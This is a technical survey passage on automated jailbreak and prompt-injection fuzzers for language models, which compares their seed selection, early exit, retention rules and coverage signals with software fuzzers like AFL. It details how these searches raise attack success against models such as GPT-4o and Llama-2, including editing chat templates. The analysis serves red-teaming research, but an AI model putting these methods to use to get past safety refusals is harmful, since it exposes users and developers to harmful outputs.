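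Counting the queries used to find the five best templates removes most of that saving. Yu and colleagues had found them by trying 77 templates on 100 questions, which took 7,700 queries. Spread over the 46 questions, that adds 167 queries per question, for a total of about 190 each. The filter is worthwhile if the tester reuses the five templates on many more questions, or needed the initial test anyway.

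Mutating the 47 templates that had failed on every question led to success on 21 of the 46 questions. In multi-question mode, with 50,000 queries, a pool of only these 47 templates produced five templates that together covered 93% of the questions, compared with 87% for the full pool. It is therefore worth continuing to try seeds with poor records when the query budget is large, but not when it is only a few dozen queries.

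### When every attempt fails

UCB and MCTS-Explore need some successes to guide their choice of seeds. If every seed has an average reward of zero, the UCB score depends only on how often the fuzzer has chosen each seed, so UCB always picks the seed chosen least often. This is equivalent to round robin, whose best template was the weakest in both comparisons.

This is a realistic problem with models that refuse almost everything. In *NeuronFuzz*, Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. None of their 64 starting templates worked on it. They ran MCTS-Explore with either the usual verdict of success or failure as the reward, or a continuous score, computed from the model's activations, that can differ between two prompts that both draw a refusal. Both versions made mutations at random positions and had 100 rounds per question. The fuzzer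 succeeded on 4% of questions with the verdict and 21% with the continuous score.

The selection rule was the same in both cases, so the reward explains the difference. But a search guided by a verdict alone can do better than 4%. LLM-Fuzzer, which rewrites whole templates instead of replacing a few words, succeeded on 48% of the questions in the same paper's main comparison. It needed about 304 responses from the model for each success, which would be expensive on a commercial service.

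### TurboFuzzLLM and early exit

Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon Web Services tried to reduce that expense in *TURBOFUZZLLM*, after finding GPTFuzzer costly to use in practice. GPTFuzzer's templates often succeeded on the same questions and failed on the harder ones, and it tested every template on every question even when the template was failing. Their fuzzer keeps GPTFuzzer's basic loop but changes how it chooses templates and mutations, adds five mutations, and stops testing bad templates early.

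The fuzzer selects templates with a bandit algorithm. It picks a template at random with a probability that starts at 1 and shrinks to 0.2. Otherwise it draws one in proportion to a learned value, so a template with a value of 0.4 is twice as likely to be drawn as one with 0.2. After each attempt, the template's new value is roughly 70% of its old value plus 30% of the latest success rate.

This gives recent results more weight than UCB's plain average does, which suits the search because TurboFuzzLLM drops a question as soon as any template succeeds on it. The remaining questions are harder, so a template's success rate early in the run overstates how well it will do later.

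The fuzzer chooses mutations with Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The action is the mutation, and the situation is the original template from which the seed descends. If shortening works well on one descendant of a template, the fuzzer will try shortening more often on that template's other descendants. The bandit that Karamcheti and colleagues added to AFL was simpler, as it learned one success rate per mutation across all seeds.

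Early exit limits the number of queries used to test each mutated template. Goel and colleagues allowed 4,000 queries for 200 questions from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, or 20 per question, compared with 500 in GPTFuzzer's experiments. Testing one template on all 200 questions takes 200 queries, so the budget would cover only 20 templates. TurboFuzzLLM instead tries the questions in random order and drops a template once it has failed on a tenth of them, with a minimum of 4 failures and a maximum of 20. A template that never works is then dropped after 20 queries, so the same budget could test 200 such templates.

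The fuzzer risks discarding a template that would have worked on a few difficult questions. A template that succeeds on 5% of questions has a 36% chance of failing on all of the first 20, and one that succeeds on 1% has an 82% chance. TurboFuzzLLM partly allows for this with a mutation that leaves the template unchanged, so a later round can try the template on questions skipped earlier if it is still in the pool.

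### The ablation on GPT-4o

Goel and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and attacked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. To make the comparison fair, they also gave GPTFuzzer the same judge and mutation model and had it drop questions after a success.

| Version | Attack success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Full TurboFuzzLLM | 98% | 20 |
| Without the new selection rules | 76% | 26 |
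| Without the new mutations | 54% | 37 |
| Without early exit | 31% | 66 |
| Without early exit and warm-up | 42% | 48 |
| GPTFuzzer | 28% | 73 |
| GPTFuzzer with 20,000 queries | 69% | 144 |

The warm-up is an opening stage in which the fuzzer tries the original templates unchanged.

Early exit is an energy rule, because it determines how many queries a mutant gets after the fuzzer has chosen its parent. Removing it from TurboFuzzLLM lowered the attack success rate by 67 percentage points, about three times the drop from removing the new selection rules. At this budget, stopping tests of bad templates mattered more than choosing better parents. With five times as many queries, GPTFuzzer reached 69%, still below the 76% that TurboFuzzLLM reached on the original budget without its new selection rules.

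However, the experiment doesn't measure the full value of seed selection. Without the new rules, the fuzzer chose mutations at random but still chose templates by tree search, which also learns from past rewards. The 22-point gain is therefore over an older learning rule. In GPTFuzzer's own ablation, the gain from learning over not learning was similar or larger.

Early exit saves queries only when the fuzzer tests each mutant on many questions, as it does when the tester wants reusable templates. In single-question mode, where the tester wants a prompt for one question, each mutant's test takes only one query, so early exit can't shorten it.

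The target model also matters, because differences in search design only show when most attempts fail. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, both fuzzers succeeded on every question and needed about three queries per success.

In the table, removing the new mutations lowers the result by 44 points, removing the selection rules lowers it by 22, and removing both early exit and the warm-up lowers it by 56. These drops total 122 points, but GPTFuzzer, which has none of these parts, is only 70 points behind. The drops sum to more than the gap because the parts depend on one another. New mutations help more when the fuzzer can test many mutants, and early exit helps more when some of those mutants are good.

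Removing the warm-up lowered the success rate from 98% to 93% with early exit in place, but raised it from 31% to 42% without early exit. This is probably because, without early exit, the warm-up tests each original template on every remaining question, which can use up much of the budget before the fuzzer has made any mutants.

Replacing only the template bandit lowered the success rate to 72%, and replacing only the Q-learning lowered it to 75%, but replacing both gave 76%. Either each selection rule is useful only alongside the other, or the figures vary by several points from run to run. Goel and colleagues report one figure per version, so small differences deserve little weight.

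The ablation shows that the full version relies on early exit more than on any other single part, but the table doesn't measure how much each part contributes on its own. A tester who added early exit to GPTFuzzer therefore shouldn't expect a gain of 67 points.

### Choosing which words to mutate

A fuzzer can also use fewer queries by making each mutant more likely to succeed. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* presents TriageFuzz, which works on one question at a time and concentrates its mutations on the parts of the prompt most likely to cause a refusal.

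TriageFuzz finds those parts by running the prompt through a surrogate, an open model on the tester's own computer. It uses the surrogate's attention weights to estimate how much each token contributes to a refusal. A few tokens account for much of the estimated total. A separate language model then rewrites those parts and changes the rest of the text only enough to keep it fluent. None of these steps uses queries to the model under test.

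The method relies on different models refusing for similar reasons. To test this, the paper trains a simple classifier on each of several open models. The classifier gives every prompt a refusal score based on activations in the model's middle layers. The scores rank prompts in much the same order across models, with rank correlations often close to 0.9.

That figure is inflated because the test set mixed harmful prompts with harmless ones. If the two groups were the same size, two models that separated them but ordered the prompts within each group at random would have a rank correlation of about 0.75. A fuzzer mutates only the harmful prompts, so the models need to agree on the order of those.

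The refusal score also sets the energy. In each round, TriageFuzz has a fixed number of mutants, B, to divide among its current prompts, and a prompt with refusal score s gets

```
quota = B × exp(−s / τ) / (sum of exp(−s / τ) over all prompts)
```

rounded to a whole number. The constant τ determines how unequal the shares are. Suppose B is 10 and three prompts have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. With τ at 0.2, they get 1, 2 and 7 mutants. With τ at 1, they get 3, 3 and 4. A prompt with a high enough score gets none and drops out.

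This is closer to a power schedule in software fuzzing than anything in GPTFuzzer, where every visit produces one mutant. It also doesn't need past successes to learn from, because prompts that all draw refusals can still have different scores.

TriageFuzz needed far fewer queries than competing methods on the models tested, which date from 2024 or earlier. On Gemma-7B, it reached a 90% success rate with 18 queries per question, while the best competing method needed 62. On LLaMA3-8B, it reached 88% with 25 queries, compared with 48.5% for the best competing method and 3% for GPTFuzzer. The comparison is uneven for GPTFuzzer because its usual pool has 77 templates, too many to try each once in 25 queries, and because it was built to find templates that work on many questions.

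In an ablation on three models, the success rate of a version that mutated random positions rose more slowly throughout the range of budgets from 10 to 25 queries. This result supports the method's choice of which tokens to change. The ablation didn't isolate the effect of the quota, so the energy rule's contribution remains unclear.

The query counts also leave out the computation used by the surrogate and by the model that rewrites the prompts. That is reasonable if the provider's limit on queries is the main constraint. A tester who owns the target model and pays only for computing time would need a comparison of total computing cost.

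### Could a fuzzer set energy by rarity?

TriageFuzz and the bandit methods give more queries to seeds that look likely to succeed, while AFLFast favours seeds on rarely taken paths. No published language model fuzzer seems to allocate queries as AFLFast does, but new fuzzers appear often, so there may be an exception.

Recent designs mostly select seeds that are likely to succeed. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026), a typical example, represents each test as a combination of attack strategies and picks the combinations with the highest vulnerability scores as parents for the next generation.

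The nearest match to AFLFast is TrustProbe, a fuzzer for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that can read files or run commands. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, use it to test whether an agent's installable add-ons, called skills, can trigger dangerous operations. The program around the language model is ordinary code, so TrustProbe can trace paths through it and measure the distance to a target, much as AFLGo does. With its default settings, it picks the seed with the highest value of

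```
relevance + 10 / (1 + distance) − times chosen (seed) − times chosen (path)
```

Relevance is a score from 0 to 10 for how well the seed exercises the intended part of the agent, and distance is the number of function calls left before the target. Suppose one seed has a relevance of 8 and is one call away, which adds 5 points, but the fuzzer has already chosen it 3 times and its path 4 times. It scores 8 + 5 − 3 − 4 = 6. A new seed with a relevance of 5 that is three calls away, which adds 2.5 points, scores 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, so the fuzzer picks the new seed.

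Like AFLFast's rule, the penalty steers the search away from heavily explored paths. But it counts how often the fuzzer has chosen a path, whereas AFLFast counts how many mutants have taken it. Unlike AFLFast's rule, it also affects only which seed comes next, because each choice leads to one run of the agent. Counting paths would not work for the model itself, which has no useful code paths.

When each run is expensive, favouring unusual seeds can reduce repetition, but it is unclear whether it leads to more discoveries. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026), which uses a language model to look for bugs in software, compares a scheduler that favours diverse seeds with random order and newest first. With 1,000 dollars to spend on model calls, 99% of the test scenarios from the diverse seeds passed a check for overlap with earlier work, compared with 90% for random order and 83% for newest first. The diverse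 seeds did not lead to more bugs, but each scheduler found only between one and six, which is too few to show a difference.

To apply AFLFast's rule to a language model, a designer would first have to find an equivalent of a path that many prompts can share.

One candidate is the type of response. Yu and colleagues sorted responses into four types when labelling data to train GPTFuzzer's judge. In a full refusal, the model rejects the request. In a partial refusal, it adopts the role or tone requested in the template but withholds the harmful content. In partial compliance, it gives the content with a warning, and in full compliance, without one. The judge merges the two kinds of refusal into one verdict, so the search cannot distinguish partial refusals from full ones.

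A rarity schedule could use this distinction. Suppose 440 of the first 500 mutants drew full refusals, 50 drew partial refusals and 10 drew some compliance. With equal visits and base scores, FAST would give a seed that drew a partial refusal nearly nine times as much energy as one that drew a full refusal. If partial refusals are often a step towards compliance, they would be like "byz" in the toy program, which got one character right without causing the crash.

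That is a large assumption, because a response can be rare when the prompt has confused the model, and mutating a confusing prompt may only produce more confusion. Four response types are also too few to distinguish among the 440 seeds that all drew full refusals. Because responses vary from run to run, the counts would also partly reflect chance.

Another candidate is the set of questions on which a template works. Goel and colleagues noticed that GPTFuzzer's templates tended to succeed on the same questions. A fuzzer could count how many templates work on each question and, for every question a template works on, give it credit of 1 divided by that count. A template that works on ten questions, each of which 50 templates work on, would get 10/50, or 0.2. A template that works on just one question, and is the only one that does, would get 1, and therefore five times as much energy. TurboFuzzLLM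 already does an extreme version of this, because it gives no reward for a question after the first success on it.

Counting by question is more reliable than counting types of refusal because it needs only the usual verdict. But it provides no information about a template that has never succeeded, and it needs results for many pairs of templates and questions. Early exit saves queries by not collecting those results. A template that TurboFuzzLLM drops after 20 failures has no results for the other 180 questions, so a fuzzer that combined early exit with counting by question would have to estimate how rare each success is from incomplete counts.

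## How published language model fuzzers compare with software fuzzers

Language model fuzzers differ most from AFL in how they decide which inputs to keep. AFL keeps an input that reaches new code even if nothing fails. Yu and colleagues mention that rule in their summary of software fuzzing, but their GPTFuzzer keeps a template only if the judge records a success. Several later designs changed GPTFuzzer's rule, but none of the jailbreak fuzzers below replaced it with one based on coverage.

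### What a success-only rule discards

Suppose a template needs three changes, and a model will comply only after all three are made. Each rewrite has a 1 in 20 chance of making any given change and never undoes one. A fuzzer that could detect and keep each change would need about 36 rewrites on average. A fuzzer that keeps only successes always starts from the original template, so a single rewrite has to make all three changes. The chance of that is 1 in 8,000, and a search with 500 queries would succeed about 6% of the time.

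The first fuzzer needs a signal that distinguishes between refused prompts, because the model refuses all the intermediate prompts and the judge therefore gives them the same verdict.

In GPTFuzzer's single-question mode, the seed pool never grows, because the fuzzer discards every failed mutant and stops at the first success. Even the 500th mutant is therefore only one mutation away from the original templates. If the target model refuses every prompt, the fuzzer also has no rewards to guide seed selection.

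This did little harm on the models of 2023, when one rewrite was often enough for a successful attack. In multi-question mode, even templates that had failed on every question could lead to successes. Yu and colleagues had only three such templates for ChatGPT, but a search starting from them produced a template that worked on all the questions. For Vicuna-7B, an open model, they had only one, and the best template derived from it worked on about 40% of the test questions.

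On GPT-OSS-20B, where no starting template worked, the search in the NeuronFuzz experiments did far better when its reward also distinguished between refusals.

### Success on easier targets as partial progress

Keeping only successful mutants is less wasteful when the fuzzer tests each mutant on many questions, because a template that works on only 1 question in 100 still joins the pool, and the fuzzer can mutate it further.

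*Papillon* (2024) uses the same idea to start from an empty seed pool. In a preliminary stage, a language model writes new templates around each question, with up to ten attempts by default. When a template works, the fuzzer adds it to the pool and stops working on that question. The harder questions that remain go to a second stage, in which the fuzzer selects seeds from this pool with GPTFuzzer's tree search and can also extend templates that worked on other questions.

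With 100 queries per question, Papillon succeeded on 80% of questions against GPT-4 and 58% against Llama-2-7B. The preliminary stage raised the GPT-4 result by just over six percentage points. The reported rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that the test set had 50 questions and that the gain was only about three of them. Lengthening the stage did not steadily raise the success rate on GPT-4, which was 74% with 5 attempts, 80% with 10, 86% with 15 and 82% with 20.

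If the model refuses every preliminary attempt, the pool is still empty when the second stage tries to select from it, and the published algorithm doesn't cover this case. Two of Papillon's three mutations need only the question, so an implementation could still generate new attempts, but it would have no earlier attempts in the pool to work from.

Papillon also discards information it has already collected. Its judge first checks whether a response is harmful, then rates it from 1 to 10 for how fully it answers the question. Only templates whose responses score at least 8 enter the pool. The developers observed harmful content in responses with scores of 4 or more, although those below 7 were sometimes only loosely related to the question. Keeping some of the templates whose responses score from 4 to 7 would require no extra queries to the model under test. It might not add many seeds, however,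 since in a human check of 169 generated prompts with scores of 7 to 10, only 3 scored 7 and 139 scored 10.

*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) applies fuzzing to prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in a model's input to override the application developer's instructions. The paper tests the method on 150 defences for each of two tasks. Each defence is a pair of protective prompts placed before and after the attacker's text. The attacker tries to extract a secret code in one task and to make the model print a set phrase in the other. A simple text search can detect either result, so judging whether an attack succeeded is much more reliable than judging whether a response is harmful.

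The tool first tries five mutations of each of 80 human-written attack prompts on 50 separate defences, which takes 20,000 queries. It ranks these seeds by how well their mutants do and keeps the best 50. A seed's own success rate may not show how well its mutants will do. Yu, Shao and colleagues traced some of their best prompts back to seeds with very low success rates. Removing the ranking lowered the success rate of the best prompt from 75% to 41% on the phrase task, and from 65% to 59% on the code task.

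In the main search, a mutant has to beat at least one defence to join the pool. PromptFuzz also stops testing and discards a mutant once it can no longer reach half the best success rate so far. If the best prompt has beaten 60% of the 150 defences, a mutant needs to beat at least 45.

If a mutant beat 20 defences that had withstood every earlier prompt, PromptFuzz would discard it for beating fewer than 45, whereas a coverage-based rule like AFL's would keep it. Yu, Shao and colleagues measure coverage as the share of defences that at least one prompt beat, but PromptFuzz's search doesn't use it. With 150,000 queries against GPT-3.5 Turbo, PromptFuzz covered 93% of defences on the code task, compared with 80% for an adapted GPTFuzzer.

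The strict rule doesn't seem to have reduced coverage. Without early termination, coverage was about one percentage point lower on both tasks, and the best prompt for the phrase task beat only 41% of defences. The queries saved on weak mutants probably made up for any unusual mutants the fuzzer lost.

PromptFuzz also beat most of the defences that had withstood every starting seed. Its prompts together beat 68% of the 38 such defences for the code task and 97% of the 30 for the phrase task. But the same seeds had worked on many other defences of the same model, so the search had a better starting point than it would against a model that refuses everything.

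### Fuzzers that never build on a mutant

FuzzLLM, which Yao and colleagues released in 2023, has no rule for retaining mutants. It breaks known jailbreaks into interchangeable parts, combines parts from different types of jailbreak, adds a harmful question, and has a language model reword the result. A judge labels the responses, but the labels don't affect which prompts come next. Some software fuzzers similarly generate inputs from a description of the file format. This kind of search can't stall for lack of successes, but it also can't use successes to guide later inputs, and it is limited to combinations of the parts that its designers supplied.

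*JBFuzz* (Gohil, 2025) uses feedback only to choose seeds. If a mutant succeeds, the fuzzer raises the weight of its parent and records the mutant as a finding, but does not add it to the seed pool. Every prompt is therefore one round of mutation away from a starting template.

JBFuzz was designed for speed. It mutates a template by replacing about a quarter of the words with synonyms, which is roughly 460 times faster than asking a language model to rewrite the template. However, JBFuzz spends 94% of its running time waiting for the model under test, which limits how much time this saves. Across nine models, it took about 60 seconds and 7 queries per question, or between 8 and 9 seconds per query. Rewriting with a language model takes about 1.2 seconds per mutant, so it would have lengthened the average search by roughly 14%. The saving is larger for faster targets such as GPT-3.5, which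 took only 1.5 seconds per query. There, rewriting with a language model would have lengthened the search by more than three quarters.

JBFuzz succeeded on all 100 test questions for eight of the nine models, including GPT-4o, and on 91 for Llama-2-7B, within 1,000 queries per model. The seeds probably explain much of this success. Gohil had ChatGPT write new templates on themes that had worked before, because developers had trained newer models to resist the public ones. Of all mutants, 89% succeeded against GPT-3.5 and 97% against Gemini 2.0, and with success rates that high, a retention rule would add little.

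These results also show how an efficiency measure can mislead. Gohil compared selection rules by how many queries the fuzzer needed to succeed on every question. But JBFuzz draws a question at random for each query, including questions it has already succeeded on. Even if every prompt worked, drawing all 100 questions at least once would take 519 queries on average. The four rules that finished needed between 435 and 624 queries, so luck in drawing questions could explain the differences between them.

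The share of mutants that succeeded is a better measure. It was 67% with random selection and 82–90% with three selection rules that learn from past results. A fourth learning rule reached only 32%, so feedback does not guarantee a better search.

### Rules that compare mutants with one another

The remaining two fuzzers replace the fixed test for success with a relative score. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) searches for weaknesses in a model's chat format, the fixed text and markers that indicate who is speaking and where the model's answer should begin. Anyone who runs an open model can edit this format. The search starts from the developer's default and changes one or more parts at a time.

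TemplateFuzz adds a new format to its search tree only if the format has an above-average success rate and barely reduces the model's accuracy on general knowledge questions. The accuracy test is similar to checking that a mutated file is still readable. Removing the format entirely can make a model produce repetitive nonsense, which is neither a useful answer nor a good starting point. TemplateFuzz also prunes formats whose descendants have stopped improving.

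This rule lets the fuzzer build on small gains, but it uses only the average success rate across questions. If the formats in the tree succeed on 40% of questions, the fuzzer drops a new one that succeeds on 35%, even if it works on questions where all the others fail.

On Llama-2-7B, the best format that TemplateFuzz found in 100 rounds succeeded on 96% of 520 harmful questions. The best templates from TurboFuzzLLM and GPTFuzzer succeeded on 59% and 42%. Part of this lead comes from what TemplateFuzz can edit. With random search, it still reached 74%, so about 15 points of its 37-point lead over TurboFuzzLLM did not depend on its search rules. The comparison also gave each fuzzer the same number of rounds, with 520 questions per round, so TurboFuzzLLM's early exit had little benefit.

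AgentVigil tests AI agents for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent will read, such as a web page. It appears to have circulated earlier as AgentFuzzer. In the published pseudocode of *AgentVigil* (2025), the update step adds each new mutant to the pool with its score, without checking whether the attack succeeded. The fuzzer chooses seeds by upper confidence bound (UCB), so it can still pick a weak mutant but usually picks a stronger one first.

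Keeping every mutant doesn't solve the problem of a model that always refuses. If all the scores are zero, UCB picks the least-visited seed, which will often be a mutant the fuzzer has just added. The search then keeps mutating its latest failed prompts, so it moves away from the starting prompts without being steered towards prompts that are more likely to work.

In the example with three changes, if rewrites never undo a useful change, a search that drifts in this way needs about 36 mutants, the same as one that can detect progress. If each rewrite has an even chance of undoing any useful change already made, a fuzzer that detects progress needs roughly 100 mutants, because it can return to its best seed after a bad rewrite. The drifting search needs about 1,500. That is still fewer than the 8,000 needed by a fuzzer that keeps only successes, so even undirected drift can help when a weakness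 is several changes away.

AgentVigil succeeded in 71% of tests against an agent using OpenAI's o3-mini model and 70% against one using GPT-4o, so it had some successes on which to base its scores.

### The designs side by side

The table gives one main result for each system. The targets, questions and judges differ, so the success rates can't be used to rank the search methods. In the access column, "queries only" means the tester sends inputs and sees the results.

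| Fuzzer | Seed source | Selection | Energy | Retention | Coverage signal | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | Sample files | Order of arrival, mostly skipping seeds that aren't favoured | Set by speed, coverage and age of the seed | New edge or count bucket | Edges and counts | Instrumented program | 2,597 edges in GNU patch, against 265 for blind fuzzing |
| GPTFuzzer (2023) | 77 human-written templates | Tree search with UCB | One mutant, tested on 1 or 100 questions | Works on at least one question | None | Queries only | Llama-2-7B: best template 60%, 50,000 queries |
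| FuzzLLM (2023) | Parts of known jailbreaks | Combines parts without feedback | No seed-specific rule | Keeps no mutants | None | Queries only | Found jailbreaks in open and commercial models of 2023 |
| Papillon (2024) | None | Tree search with UCB | One mutant per query, up to 100 per question | Judge's score of 8 or more | None | Queries only | GPT-4: 80%, 100 queries per question |
| PromptFuzz (2024) | 80 human-written prompts, cut to 50 | Tree search with UCB | One mutant, tested on up to 150 defences | Beats a defence and avoids early termination | Reported, but not used in the search | Queries only | GPT-3.5 Turbo: best prompt 65% and 75% on two tasks, 150,000 queries each |
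| TurboFuzzLLM (2025) | Existing templates | Bandit for templates, Q-learning for mutations | One mutant, with early exit | Success, as in GPTFuzzer | None | Queries only | GPT-4o: 98%, 4,000 queries |
| JBFuzz (2025) | New templates written by ChatGPT | Random, weighted by past success | One mutant, one query | Keeps no mutants as seeds | None | Queries only | GPT-4o: 100%, under 1,000 queries |
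| AgentVigil (2025) | Injection prompts | UCB over all seeds | No separate rule in the pseudocode | Adds every scored mutant | No separate term in the selection formula | Queries only | Agents using o3-mini and GPT-4o: 71% and 70% |
| TemplateFuzz (April 2026) | Default chat format | Tree search with pruning | One mutant, tested for success and accuracy | Above-average success, little loss of accuracy | None | Control of the chat format | Llama-2-7B: best format 96%, 100 rounds |

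Seed selection in the language model fuzzers draws heavily on existing research, and six of the eight use a bandit rule or a tree search. Their energy rules are much simpler. Where the design is clear, each visit to a seed produces one mutant, and the fuzzers differ mainly in how many questions or defences they try that mutant on.

### Fuzzing or evolutionary search?

Most of these systems are evolutionary algorithms and could be described without mentioning fuzzing. They keep a population of prompts, change them, use their success rate as the measure of fitness, and favour the best ones as parents. One of GPTFuzzer's five mutations merges two templates, much as genetic algorithms recombine parents. When Yu and colleagues tried each mutation alone, merging produced the best results.

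However, AFL is also evolutionary in this broad sense, and Gohil uses the term "evolutionary fuzzing" for the whole approach of mutating seeds from a pool. AFL keeps an input that does something new, even if the input comes no measurably closer to causing a crash, whereas most of the language model fuzzers reward inputs for doing better at a known task.

TemplateFuzz's specialised search rules helped, but a standard genetic algorithm achieved most of the same result. When Shen and colleagues replaced the rules with the genetic algorithm, the best format's success rate fell from 96% of questions to 83%. With five formats to try on each question, the success rate was 100% with the specialised rules and 98% with the genetic algorithm.

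Defenders of the fuzzing label can reply that black-box fuzzing has never needed coverage, starting with Miller's first tests in 1990. Yu and colleagues explicitly place GPTFuzzer in this tradition, and the *Papillon* and PromptFuzz papers do the same for their own tools.

That is a good defence of the name but a weaker reason to expect good results, because black-box fuzzers make up for missing feedback by trying very many inputs. Böhme's random generator ran 4 billion inputs in a few seconds, whereas GPTFuzzer's 50,000 queries test only 500 templates. PromptFuzz's 150,000 queries test about 1,000 prompts if each prompt is tried against all 150 defences.

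GPTFuzzer also differs from ordinary black-box fuzzing in that it mutates its successful templates to make new ones. This approach is closer to the crash-based scheduler that Böhme and colleagues criticised for favouring known errors. Yu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in GPTFuzzer. Its templates often share expressions and structures with the human-written ones, and it has difficulty finding new patterns of attack.

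GPTFuzzer can therefore fairly be called a black-box fuzzer, but AFL's success is weak evidence for GPTFuzzer's design, because AFL relies on coverage feedback and GPTFuzzer has no equivalent. Gohil points out that a tester who sees only a language model's responses has no quick way to instrument it. A tester with access to the model's weights can at least record its activations on every prompt.

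## Neuron activations as coverage

Researchers began using activations as coverage in 2017, several years before the first jailbreak fuzzers. Most of the early work tested image classifiers, and it produced many competing definitions of coverage. Each has its own unit, which determines the inputs a fuzzer would keep.

### From DeepXplore to NLC

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage with DeepXplore, their tool for testing neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold, often zero, on at least one test input. The idea comes from counting the statements a program executes. A neuron with an activation of zero has no effect on later neurons, much as a skipped line of code has no effect on the result.

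Their example is a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, in which one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. If the network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car, ordinary test pictures will rarely reveal the error, because few of them show red noses. Neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so a picture of a red car and a picture of an ordinary face would together cover both neurons, even though no picture of a red nose had been tested.

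DeepXplore runs several networks trained for the same task and treats a disagreement between them as a likely error. It alters an image in small steps using gradients, which measure how changing each pixel would affect the networks. The steps move one network towards a different answer from the others and raise the activation of a neuron that no earlier input has activated. Pei and colleagues combined these two aims because high neuron coverage alone might not expose many errors.

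Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed several finer units:

- For k-multisection coverage, the tester records each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data and divides that range into k equal sections. Coverage is the share of all sections that the tests have reached.
- Neuron boundary coverage is the share of the regions outside those ranges, one below and one above for each neuron, that the tests have reached. Strong neuron activation coverage uses only the regions above.
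- Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one input.
- Top-k patterns are the different combinations of most active neurons, taken across all layers. The measure is the number of patterns seen so far.

Ma and colleagues started with ordinary test images and added adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause a wrong answer. Coverage generally rose, and on ResNet-50, a large image classifier, boundary coverage went from 4.1% to as much as 11.5%. They concluded that tests with higher coverage may be more likely to reveal defects. But adding the adversarial images doubled the size of the test set, so some of the increase may have come from running more images.

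The pattern measure had a different problem. On ResNet-50, 5,000 ordinary images produced 4,999 patterns, even with k set to 1, so a fuzzer that kept every image with a new pattern would have kept nearly all of them.

TensorFuzz, by Odena and Goodfellow, uses AFL's loop with a new test for coverage. It treats a mutated input's activations as a point in space and finds the nearest point among earlier inputs. If the distance is greater than a chosen value L, the mutant joins the pool. The fuzzer often worked well with only the network's final scores or the layer before them, without recording every activation. The same test could use distances between text embeddings instead.

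Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier that contained a deliberately unsafe calculation. TensorFuzz found an input that caused a numerical error in each of ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples. They also tested a small language model that had learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time, measuring coverage after the model had read the prompt but before it wrote anything. Both methods made the model repeat words, but in 24 hours TensorFuzz got it to write six of ten banned words and random search got it to write one. They ran each method only once on this model.

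Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, objected that the neurons in a layer work together, so a measure should describe the layer as a whole. Their measure, neural coverage (NLC), uses covariance, which is positive if two neurons' activations tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls.

```
cov(a, b)      = average over inputs of (a − mean of a) × (b − mean of b)
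NLC of a layer = sum of |cov(a, b)| over all pairs / m²
```

Here m is the number of neurons in the layer. The sum covers every ordered pair of neurons, including each neuron paired with itself. The network's NLC is the total over all layers, and it is higher when activations are more spread out.

### Three inputs on a four-neuron layer

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and three prompts produce the activations below. Prompt B is a paraphrase of A, and C is about something else.

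| Prompt | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, A activates only neuron 1, so neuron coverage is 25%. B activates the same neuron and adds nothing. C activates neuron 2, which brings coverage to 50%.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.25, the paraphrase counts as new coverage because neuron 2's activation rises from 0.2 on A to 0.3 on B. At 0, A alone gives 75% coverage and C raises it to 100%, after which no prompt can add more.

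For k-multisection coverage, suppose every neuron ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data and k is 4, which makes 16 sections. For TensorFuzz, let L be 0.5. The distance from A to B is 0.14 and from A to C is 1.03, so the fuzzer would keep A and C. The table shows each measure after each prompt.

| Measure | After A | After B | After C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
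| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 4-multisection coverage | 4 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Top-1 patterns | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| TensorFuzz, inputs kept | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| NLC | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.041 |

The paraphrase hardly changes NLC, as a tester would want. But unlike coverage of program code, NLC can fall when a tester adds a test. With only A and C, NLC is 0.051, and adding B lowers it to 0.041 because B lies close to A and reduces the average spread.

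Yuan and colleagues deal with this by ignoring any input that would lower the value, so the result depends on the order of the inputs. The order A, B, C ends at 0.041, while A, C, B ends at 0.051. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that order alone could lower NLC by up to 10.42% in their experiments. TensorFuzz's rule also depends on order. If three inputs lie in a line, each 0.4 from the next, a fuzzer with L at 0.5 keeps two if it starts at one end but only one if it starts in the middle.

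Kim and colleagues also point out that NLC has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to judge what share of the work is done or when to stop. This matters less in fuzzing, where the fuzzer only checks whether a mutant raised the value, and they accept that NLC could still guide a search if not for the problem of falling values.

### Early doubts about neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is easy to complete. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that 25 randomly chosen images gave nearly 100% neuron coverage of a digit classifier, a result that Odena and Goodfellow cite. The paper also proves that neuron coverage is a weaker requirement than sign-sign coverage. Sign-sign coverage of two neurons in neighbouring layers requires a pair of inputs. Both neurons must change sign from one input to the other, while every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its sign.

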